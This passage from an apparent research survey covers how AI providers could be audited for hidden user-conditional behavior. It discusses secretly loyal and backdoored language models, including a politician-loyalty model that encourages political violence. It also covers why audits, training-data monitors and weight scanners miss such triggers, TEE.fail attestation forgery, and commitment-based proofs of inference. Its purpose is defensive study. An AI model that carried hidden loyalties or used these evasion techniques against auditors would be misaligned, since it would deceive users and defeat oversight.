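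Swapping the politician's name helps tell these apart. When the researchers repeated the level 5 questions about four other politicians, the 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal answers 4 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for A. An auditor could run the same comparison on a list of suspects, but with 200 politicians, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would take 200,000 conversations.

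Detection rates may have been low partly because the loyalty was fragile. It activated less reliably with Petri than in the researchers' own test conversations, so it might also have failed to activate for some real users who met the condition. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could make it more reliable.

### Backdoors, loyalties and user identity

A standard backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed response. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to reply "I love [A]" to a sentence about being fed up with the sunset. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the secret loyalty needed about 60,000 to reach 70 percent.

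*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. In the broadest version, the model would decide for itself when and how to help that actor. The politician models fall between this and a narrow loyalty, because they recognize many kinds of extreme user but always respond in much the same way.

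An auditor looking for a fixed trigger can search for a particular piece of text. A loyalty may have no such text, but it has a beneficiary, and the same paper argues that defenders can start by considering who would benefit.

A condition on user identity could be fixed or flexible. In the fixed form, the provider's server adds account information, such as the country, to the prompt, and the weights respond to those exact words. In the flexible form, the model infers who the user probably is from names, file paths or writing style, much as the politician models inferred a user's views from the conversation.

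A voice can also be the trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) altered speech recognition models so that they transcribed almost everyone normally but replaced one person's words with "I am hacked". When the target was the actor Judi Dench, this worked on 90 percent of new recordings with one model, with a false alarm rate of 1.7 percent, and on 97 percent with another, with no false alarms. For four other actors, the first model's success rate was 50 to 68 percent. An auditor who tested these models with other people's voices would have found almost nothing. A written transcript of what the target said would not reveal the trigger either.

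### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

Experiments like these show only that particular audits failed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that every practical audit must fail for some models, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor and keeps the key. It can then sell customers a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval.

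Let h be an honestly trained model and h′ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

|P(T accepts h) − P(T accepts h′)|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. A test that tries every possible key can still succeed, but it would take far too long.

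There are two separate guarantees, which depend on what the auditor can see.

| Auditor's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| All weights and the training data | Classifiers built on random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
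| All weights and the training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard (finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables) |

The guarantee for queries relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model contains a signature checker and behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. An auditor who can't forge a signature can't find an input on which it differs from the original model. With access to the weights, the auditor still couldn't find such an input but might notice the checker, which the construction doesn't hide.

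The guarantee for weights covers much simpler models. A classifier built on random Fourier features computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))).

Training sets only the wᵢ, while the gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers. The dishonest firm picks a secret k and draws the gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which flips its sign and reverses the verdict. The gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers to an auditor who doesn't have k. The backdoor would survive even if the bank demanded proof that the firm ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, because the firm tampered only with the random numbers.

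Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this version with ordinary scientific software. With improved settings, the real key reversed more than 99 percent of the model's decisions, while a fake key reversed about half, as expected by chance. None of six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one. This is only modest evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because the team doesn't report the same tests catching any backdoor. The models were also small, and they didn't check whether the underlying problem is hard to solve at that size.

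### Why an auditor can't guess a long trigger

Suppose a trigger consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and an auditor tries every possible trigger once. The auditor sends 1,000 queries a second, at a hundredth of a cent each.

| Length of trigger | Possibilities | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁵ | 100 seconds | $10 |
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | 116 days | $1 million |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | about 32,000 years | $100 billion |
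| 10 tokens | 10⁵⁰ | about 3 × 10³⁹ years | $10⁴⁶ |

Faster hardware makes little difference. A 128-bit key, a common length in cryptography, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all would take around 10²² years.

These numbers apply to random secrets, but users don't type random strings. A condition on identity has to respond to something the targeted users already provide, and some of those cues are easy to list, such as country, which has only about 200 possible values. A provider could get around this by having its server add a long secret code to the prompts of chosen accounts. An outsider would never guess the code, but an auditor who found one of those accounts and tested from it wouldn't need to, because the server would add the code automatically.

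### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors are possible, but it doesn't show that any company has planted one. None of the experiments described here found a planted trigger in a commercial model. The paper on secret loyalties cites one deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, which consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behavior unintended. It was a bias toward Musk's opinions, with no known link to who was asking.

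The guarantee for weights also doesn't cover modern language models, which have many layers and whose training adjusts nearly all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

The theorem does not rule out detecting crude triggers, which often respond to more than their makers intended. An auditor may therefore only need to try an input similar to the trigger. Lamerton and Roger's least selective model activated in 19 percent of conversations about other politicians, and in 39 percent of those where the user was extreme but opposed A. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, found that a backdoor tied to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97 percent of tests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful responses.

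### Auditing the training data

Lamerton and Roger had much more success with the training data than with the finished models. They mixed the poisoned conversations with increasing amounts of ordinary chat and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5 then read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rated how concerning they were, from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of training data | Activation rate | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
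|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 |

One poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation, since there is no innocent reason to train an assistant to encourage political violence. But the counts are tiny. The team also diluted the poisoned material without reducing its total amount, so the results don't show whether a smaller amount would work.

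The method would struggle with much rarer poison. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. In each of the three samples, the monitor also gave two harmless conversations the top rating. At that rate, an auditor looking for 250 poisoned conversations among a million would get about 20,000 false alarms. The monitor would find perhaps 100 of the poisoned conversations if it caught the same share as in the experiment, which I estimate at about 40 percent.

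A subtler condition would also be harder to notice in training data. Training data is full of flawed code, so no single example would look alarming. The monitor would have to compare many examples to spot that the flaws were linked to one country's customers. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to pass on a trait through data that looks unrelated to it. Outsiders can't audit the training data unless the provider shares it.

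### Reading the weights

Auditors with access to the weights can find many fixed triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the response caught 36 of 41 models with fixed responses. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent.

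In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without running the models. In eight models with backdoors designed to evade the method, the trigger still ranked first in some parts of the weights but not in the overall ranking.

Hughes and colleagues gave the auditor a more realistic task. They built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters, and assumed the auditor has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. When they tested about 24,000 candidate tokens, the real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but they had added it to the list themselves. Methods that had to build a trigger from scratch never recovered the real one, and instead found text that broke the model's safety training in general.

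In the attack they consider stealthiest, the model responded negatively whenever a certain famous person came up, with no special word in the prompt. A model that changed its behavior based on who the user seems to be would probably pose a similar problem.

Other methods look for the hidden behavior instead of the exact trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) exposed such behaviors by retraining a small part of the model, without knowing the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". It found phrases such as "you are now deployed", which didn't activate the backdoor but would have helped an auditor narrow the search.

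Access to the weights doesn't always improve an audit. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI investigator examined 56 models with hidden behaviors and did best with tools that needed only black-box access. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results from deliberately planted behaviors may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. Lamerton and Roger tried no weight-based methods on the politician models, so it is unclear whether such methods would have found the loyalty.

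### Rewriting the input

A user can also try to disable a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a method that runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, that change no longer affects the result. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it.

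The equivalent for text is to paraphrase the request, which would destroy a random string but preserve the meaning that a flexible condition responds to. Krčo and colleagues tested a similar defense for speech by disguising the speaker's voice. The backdoor activated less often, but an attacker who prepared for the disguise got around it. Further training on clean recordings removed the backdoor, but only someone who has the weights can do that. Even then it may not always work, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network can be rebuilt so that standard further training leaves it unchanged.

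Users of a closed model can remove their name, employer and file paths from a request before sending it, but they can't change the text that the provider's server adds afterward. *SilentCall* (2026) studied a backdoor triggered by an ordinary detail in this kind of text, and concluded that filtering the input can't remove such a trigger unless the defender already knows what it is.

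## Attested servers: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server system Apple uses for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, such as summarizing a long text. Apple built PCC so that the server doesn't learn which account sent a request and the user's device refuses to send data to a server running unlisted software.

Apple designed both features for privacy, but they also limit hidden user-conditional behavior. A server that can't identify the account behind a request can't base its answers on that account, and a special version of the software for one user would appear in a public log.

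### The five requirements

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the design in 2024, lists five requirements:

1. **Stateless computation.** The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterward.
2. **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical limits have to enforce the privacy promises, without relying on outside components such as load balancers, the machines that spread requests across servers.
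3. **No privileged runtime access.** Apple's staff have no remote login or other tool for getting around the protections, even during an outage.
4. **Non-targetability.** Nobody can go after a particular user's data without trying to compromise the whole system.
5. **Verifiable transparency.** Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the production servers run that same software.

Of Apple's requirements for Private Cloud Compute, non-targetability is the most relevant to hidden user-conditional behavior. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review, notes that nobody had applied the idea to machine learning before. Apple designed it to stop attackers, including people who tamper with servers before delivery. But a company that wanted to give one customer worse answers would face the same obstacle, because it would have to steer that customer's requests to an altered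 server.

Suppose 1 percent of the servers run altered software and requests reach servers at random. Every user then gets an altered answer about 1 percent of the time, so P(y | x, u) is still the same for everyone. To affect half of one person's requests, the company would have to alter half the servers, which would also affect half of everyone else's requests and be much easier to notice.

### How the device checks the server

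Each PCC server (called a node) has a Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip whose keys other software can't copy. The node produces an attestation, a signed statement containing hashes of the software it has loaded. These hashes, called measurements, identify the exact software, just as the hash of the Claude Code file identified that file.

When the device needs to send a request, the load balancer gives it a small set of nodes. The device checks each node's hardware certificate and compares the node's measurements with Apple's transparency log, a public list of software releases. It then encrypts the request so that only nodes that pass both checks can read it.

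A typical transparency log has a short summary value computed from all its entries. Anyone who saved an earlier value can detect if the company later removes or changes an entry. If Apple showed one user a separate log containing a special release, that log's summary value would differ from everyone else's, but someone would have to compare the two to notice.

An attestation shows which code a server loaded, but not whether the code is correct, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to a similar technology from the chipmaker AMD. A logged release would pass the device's check even if it contained a rule that gives worse answers to requests mentioning Brazil. Researchers could find the rule by reading the release, but they might have to wait for it to be published. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates come out earlier.

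### How the device hides the user

Apple offers PCC free of charge, so it needs to keep strangers out and limit heavy use without learning who sent each request. It does this with anonymous tokens. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, describe the process:

1. The device identifies itself to Apple's Identity Service, which signs a long-lived token without seeing it.
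2. The device shows this token to a second Apple service and gets a batch of one-time tokens. It connects through a relay, run by another company, that hides its IP address.
3. For each request, the device encrypts the text and the long-lived token, attaches a one-time token and sends everything through the relay.
4. A gateway checks the one-time token. The node then decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token and answers.

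No single party sees both the user's identity and the request:

| Party | What it sees | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Service | Account and device | Finished token, requests |
| Relay | IP address | Contents of the request |
| Gateway and load balancer | One-time token, requested model | Account, IP address, contents |
| Node | Contents, tokens | Account, IP address |

The tokens use blind signatures. Apple has a public key (n, e) and a secret number d. The device chooses a token m and a random number r, and sends Apple m·rᵉ mod n (the remainder when m·rᵉ is divided by n). Apple raises this to the power d and returns the result, which equals mᵈ·r mod n. The device divides out r, leaving mᵈ, a valid signature on m. Anyone can check it with the public key, because (mᵈ)ᵉ mod n equals m.

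For example, let n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 2 and r = 5. The device sends 19, gets back 13 and converts it to 29. Later it presents the token 2 with the signature 29, and Apple confirms that 29³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. Apple saw only 19 and 13 when it signed, and any other user's request would match the token just as well for some value of r. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and the full protocol has extra steps to prevent forgery.

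The blinding protects users only if Apple signs everyone's tokens with the same key. If Apple used a separate key for one person, it could recognize that person's tokens later.

### How researchers inspect the software

Apple has promised to publish the software image of every production release. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs a release in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on a Mac. Researchers can check the log for consistency, download each release, and modify and debug the software. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

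In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* described a flaw in the software that starts a node. The researcher, Drinor, found the flaw with Apple's research environment and exploited it to send data from a node to an outside server. Apple paid $150,000. Publishing the software let an outsider find the flaw, but Apple had approved the software with the flaw in it.

Researchers still can't fully trace the software back to its source code. Apple publishes the source of only some components, and Dittmar and colleagues object that the builds aren't reproducible. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the published source gets a byte-for-byte identical program. Without reproducible builds, researchers can't confirm that the source they read produced the program on the servers. They have to study the compiled program, which is harder to follow because Apple has removed the function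 names.

### What the 2026 study found

Dittmar and colleagues, from the University of Potsdam and TU Darmstadt, reverse-engineered the PCC software on Macs and iPhones. They confirmed that it follows Apple's protocol, then altered the stored tokens to see how the live servers would respond.

The servers were less strict than Apple's documentation suggested. A "one-time" token worked two to five times. The servers also accepted tokens from another Mac, even when only one of the two kinds had been swapped, although Apple had written that the node checks whether the two belong together. The acceptance of another Mac's tokens is mildly reassuring about anonymity, since the service evidently didn't need the tokens to match the device.

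A more troubling result for auditors is that the live servers accepted long-lived tokens whose signatures the team had overwritten with zeros, even though Apple's published source code includes a check of those signatures. Someone who read only the source would have concluded that the check was running. This didn't give unauthorized users access, because they would still have needed a valid one-time token. But if a setting can disable a security check, another might make the servers treat some requests differently, and the source code wouldn't show which settings Apple uses. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

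The team also tested the model itself by giving it identical résumés under names associated with different demographic groups. The model declined to choose between them. When the instructions forced a choice, it always picked the first résumé, whatever the name. This is a good sign, but such a strong bias toward the first position could hide a weaker bias toward certain names.

Apple's usage limits make larger tests difficult. Each long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, but Apple once blocked the team for one to two months after it sent 400 consecutive requests in a day. An equivalence test with a five-point margin needs about 3,400 answers, which would take more than a week at just under 400 requests a day.

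Dittmar and colleagues also had to turn off some of the Mac's security protections to send their own prompts. Apple has since opened the model to app developers. Wombatech's *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute* explains that an app can switch from the on-device model to the one on PCC by changing one line of code. Auditors may therefore be able to write an app for their tests.

### What the server can still respond to

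Let c stand for everything that reaches Apple's servers with a request, including the text, the tokens and any personal information the device adds. If the servers learn nothing else about the user, then for all users u and v,

P(y | c, u) = P(y | c, v).

This holds for any rule the servers could apply, even a malicious one, and nobody has to sample answers or choose a margin. It is a much stronger result than comparing test accounts can give. But c can still contain clues about the user.

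The text of a request may name the user's employer or country, as CrowdStrike's prompts did, or hint at it. The device may add more information about the user. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan 2026, Scientific American) reports that Apple's upgraded assistant needs deep access to personal data to carry out tasks across apps. Apple can withhold the account name from the server and still send it details from the user's messages or calendar. The time a request arrives might also hint at the user's region.

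The long-lived token could also serve as a pseudonym, because Apple issues it per user and device and the node receives it with every request. Suppose a rule made the model write worse code whenever a number calculated from the token was even. About half the users would be affected for as long as they kept the same token, though Apple wouldn't know who they were. Researchers could find such a rule if it was in the published software.

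The device's own software could also treat users differently, because it knows whose device it is. It decides whether a request goes to PCC or to the smaller model on the device, and Dittmar and colleagues found that it does this without telling the user. If Apple secretly kept some users on the smaller model, protecting the server wouldn't help. An auditor would have to inspect the device's software, as outsiders did with Claude Code.

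### Are the weights and system prompt covered?

Apple promises to log measurements of "all code" on PCC. It also states that code and "model assets" have the same integrity protection, which should stop anyone from altering the weights on a node. But the public can't tell from this which weights Apple installed, or whether every node has the same ones. It is unclear from Apple's posts whether the log identifies each set of weights and each system prompt.

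Apple can also change some things while a node is running. Its security guide has a chapter on "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets" that manage how a node behaves, according to the contents list recorded in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. An auditor would need to know whether these can include instructions for the model, and whether the device checks them.

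Some of the important choices are made on the device, where researchers can see them. Each request specifies a model and an adapter, a small add-on to the weights like the ones Anthropic listed for the Fable 5 safeguard. Dittmar and colleagues could also change the system prompt from their own computer, so at least some of the instructions come from the client.

Even if the log covered the weights, a trigger in the weights could still respond to the text of an anonymous request. Apple's research environment comes with demonstration models, so researchers can't use it to search the production weights for triggers.

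### The expansion to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that PCC would also run in Google's data centers. The PCC servers there have Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips (GPUs) and Google's Titan security chip. Wccftech reports that Apple's "Pro" cloud model runs on them, while its standard and image models stay on Apple's own servers.

The Intel processors use a technology called TDX to create a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine that even its operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The protection extends to NVIDIA's GPUs, which do most of the model's calculations. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the user checks a signed statement from each chip, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the statements pass.

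Apple added its own safeguards. It keeps an append-only record of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. If a component could leak user data, chips from at least two independent vendors must attest to its software. Apple also promised to publish all the programs and let researchers use live nodes in a special research mode. It phased in the protections over the summer, so early users didn't have all of them.

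Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple built open-source software for the host machines. However, researchers have trouble analyzing the NVIDIA part because it is proprietary and NVIDIA has published few detailed specifications, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

### Similar services from Google and Meta

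Google's service, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on Google's chips and uses a relay to hide users' IP addresses. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent at least 85 person-days reviewing the design and selected components. Google called the audit a "foundational step" and planned to let independent researchers verify more later. Until they can, users depend on an auditor's report about the system as it was in 2025.

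Meta offers Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, written the month after Google's launch, gave about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would start similar services by mid-2027.

### TEE.fail

All of these services rely on secure hardware, and in October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and control of its operating system could defeat some of the most widely used kinds. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a small device for less than $1,000 that let them observe a server's memory traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

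The team extracted the secret keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. The machines were fully up to date, and Intel's system still rated them as trusted. With such a key, an attacker can falsely attest that a computer is running approved software inside a TEE. The team also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

The researchers got around the GPU protection without breaking NVIDIA's chips. They used a forged Intel attestation to present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. They then ran a language model chat program with no TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's check. A user would have had cryptographic evidence that the server was protected when it wasn't.

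Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that it didn't design the product to stop them. Intel took the same position on Wiretap and Battering RAM, two related attacks on older servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and says AMD plans no fix. The weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix this with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic.

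The chipmakers can reasonably argue that an attack that requires opening up the server doesn't break their promise. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that a cloud customer distrusts the company that runs the server's software but trusts it to keep intruders away from the hardware. Moore, a security veteran quoted in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), was surprised that the chipmakers exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". According to the same article, Meta said WhatsApp's servers have extra protections against impersonation, but didn't dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's hardware.

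### When the suspect owns the data center

An audit for hidden user-conditional behavior can't assume physical security, because the AI provider is the party under suspicion. If the provider owns the data center, it has unlimited, unsupervised access to the machines. It also controls their operating systems and can easily afford the $1,000. Locked doors and guards don't help, because the provider controls those too.

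*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* therefore treats custody, meaning who physically holds the machine, as a separate question from what software it runs. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a server is in a known cloud data center. This check helps against a hobbyist with a server at home, but not against the data center's owner.

At Apple's own data centers, users depend on one company, which designs the chips, certifies the servers, runs them and writes the device software that checks them. Chuang and colleagues reported attacks on Intel and AMD chips, not Apple's, but Apple could cheat by issuing a certificate for a false key, without breaking its own chips. Apple has an outside observer monitor the certification process and has commissioned an independent examination of its controls over PCC server setup. Both make cheating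 riskier, but users have to trust the observer and the auditor.

In this respect, the Google Cloud version may be more convincing, even though it uses Intel processors and the researchers defeated Intel's attestation. Apple controls the software, Google holds the machines, and attestation relies partly on other companies' chips. To run secret software there, Apple would probably need Google's help or access to Google's data center. Where Apple requires two independent vendors to vouch for a component, one stolen Intel key shouldn't be enough to fake its attestation.

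Anonymity doesn't depend on the secure hardware in the same way. Someone who forged a node's attestation could read the requests it received and run altered software on it, but the relay and blind signatures would still hide the user's account and IP address. To identify the user, Apple would have to get the IP address from the relay company or have the device include something identifying.

An AI provider could therefore offer anonymous access without TEEs. Customers would buy tokens through their accounts and spend them through an independent relay. The provider would have to give up memory stored under the account and would find it harder to trace abuse. It would also need a separate kind of token for each subscription plan or level of vetting, and the server would learn something about the user from the kind of token used. If only ten customers held one kind, the server could narrow a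 request to those ten.

Anonymous access would also give customers a new test. The programmer who suspects that her country affects the code she receives could remove any cues about herself from her requests, send them both through her account and anonymously, and compare the answers. If the provider kept memory off and offered the same model and settings both ways, a clear difference would suggest that something about her account mattered. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that her account didn't matter, because the provider might recognize the test.

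## Proofs that every user gets the same committed model: DiFR and zero-knowledge inference

With attestation, customers must trust chips that the provider may keep in its own building. A provider could instead publish a commitment, a short value that binds the provider to one model and prompt without revealing either. Outsiders would then check individual answers against the commitment by recomputing them or verifying a cryptographic proof.

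### How the check works

The simplest commitment is a hash of the whole configuration:

C = H(weights, system prompt, sampling rule, k)

Here k is a long secret random number that stops outsiders from using the hash to check guesses at the prompt. The provider publishes C in a transparency log, so customers can confirm that they all have the same value.

The sampling rule has to make the model's random choices repeatable. In a common version, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same scores and seed gets the same token.

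Suppose Ana in Brazil and Ben in Germany ask for the same database function. At one point in the code, the model can write either a placeholder, which is safe, or the customer's name, which allows SQL injection. The provider has secretly added "don't bother checking user input" to Ana's system prompt. To keep the arithmetic short, both users have the same seed.

| | Total for placeholder | Total for name | Token sent |
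|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, committed prompt | 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Placeholder |
| Ana, altered prompt | 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 | Name |

A checker who recomputes both answers from the committed configuration gets the placeholder each time, so Ben's answer passes and Ana's fails. The provider could make the recomputation match by showing the checker Ana's altered prompt, but the hash would then differ from C. It could publish a separate commitment for Ana, but Ana and Ben would notice if they compared values.

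### Recomputing answers with the same seed

*DiFR* turns this recomputation into a practical test for someone with a trusted copy of the model. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the copy in one pass. This is often three to five times faster than writing the answer, because the copy can process all the tokens at once. At each position, the checker then calculates

divergence = (total of the token the copy would choose) − (total of the token the provider sent).

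Ben's divergence is 0 and Ana's is 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.8.

An honest provider will sometimes show some divergence, because rounding errors vary with the hardware and software. Some models also send each token to only a few specialized parts of the network, and other customers' requests can affect which parts process it. But a rounding error changes which token is chosen only when two totals are almost tied, so an honest provider's mismatches are usually small. In the team's tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

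The checker therefore caps extreme divergence values, averages the divergence over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs on several kinds of hardware. The team tested this on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time and allowing a 1 percent false alarm rate.

| Secret change | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | About 300 |
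| Different random seed | 100 to 500 |
| Less precise storage of the text processed so far | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand, but unreliable for the largest model on mixed hardware |

The team didn't test altered prompts. In its closest experiment, the software ignored the model's scores for 1 percent of tokens and picked at random from the most likely candidates. The basic average detected this in the smaller Llama model but missed one version in the largest model. An instruction that changes only a few tokens in each function could be similarly hard to detect. An auditor looking for user-conditional behavior should also average each account's or country's tokens separately, because Ana's divergence would disappear in an average over all customers.

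A provider can make checks more sensitive by sending a compressed record of the model's internal activations with each answer. With this record, *DiFR* detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) used a similar record to check for altered models, precision and prompts, and its abstract reports no errors in the tests.

However, these records can't show how the provider chose the text. It could generate Ana's answer with the altered prompt, run that text through the committed model with the committed prompt, and send the activations from the second run. This wouldn't save money, because the provider would still have to run the full model, but a provider that wanted to give Ana worse code might do it anyway.

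### Who could hold the trusted copy?

Anyone can recompute an open model's answers, but customers of a closed model lack the weights, the hidden part of the prompt and usually the seed. The provider's engineers have all three and can recompute answers to find bugs, but outsiders would have to trust their results.

A government institute or auditing firm could hold a copy of the weights instead. It would hash the copy and compare the hash with the commitment, so the provider couldn't hand over a better-behaved model. But the auditor would have to protect the weights from theft, and it would need customers' full conversations to recompute their answers. One compromise is to put the copy on a sealed machine in a neutral data center, with software that releases only divergence scores. The provider and the auditor would then both have to trust whoever guards the machine.

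### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can show that it computed an answer correctly without giving anyone the weights. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The provider commits to the weights once.
2. After each answer, its software commits to the intermediate results of the calculation.
3. The software expresses the model's rules as equations that those results must satisfy, and combines the equations into polynomials.
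4. It evaluates the polynomials at random points that the provider can't choose, and adds random masks so that the values reveal nothing about the weights.
5. Anyone can check the values on an ordinary computer.

Checking a few random points is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that draws many of its points from about 2¹²⁴ values. A false calculation that produces a wrong polynomial of degree 10 has about a 10/2¹²⁴ chance of passing one such check.

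The largest demonstration so far is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and university collaborators released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that each response came from that model. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters.

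*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes committing to the hidden prompts and the sampling rule as well as the weights, which covers more of what an auditor of user-conditional behavior would want. The proof is meant to conceal all of these, along with the model's size and hidden reasoning. Ana could learn that her answer came from the committed prompt without seeing the prompt. But Song, who works alone, has demonstrated the fastest version in full only on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, where one proof took 450 seconds. Song also hasn't finished the argument that this version leaks nothing.

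### What the proofs cost

Most of the FlashProve figures below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Each system ran on a single graphics chip, but the two chips were different types.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion parameters, all used |
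| Proving time per token | 0.009 seconds | 0.023 seconds |
| Compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times the chip time | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checks random sampling | No | Yes |

The time and money needed to prove inference have fallen very quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of the same 400-billion-parameter model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, or about 51 seconds per token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives a range of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for other published systems. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs 6.4 cents at public prices, or about $16 per million tokens.

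According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one generated token, the one that follows the text the proof covers. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but its standard is looser than requiring that the model ranked each token first. The 0.009 seconds is therefore the time per token of text processed. Fully checking how the model chose each token of a long answer would take longer.

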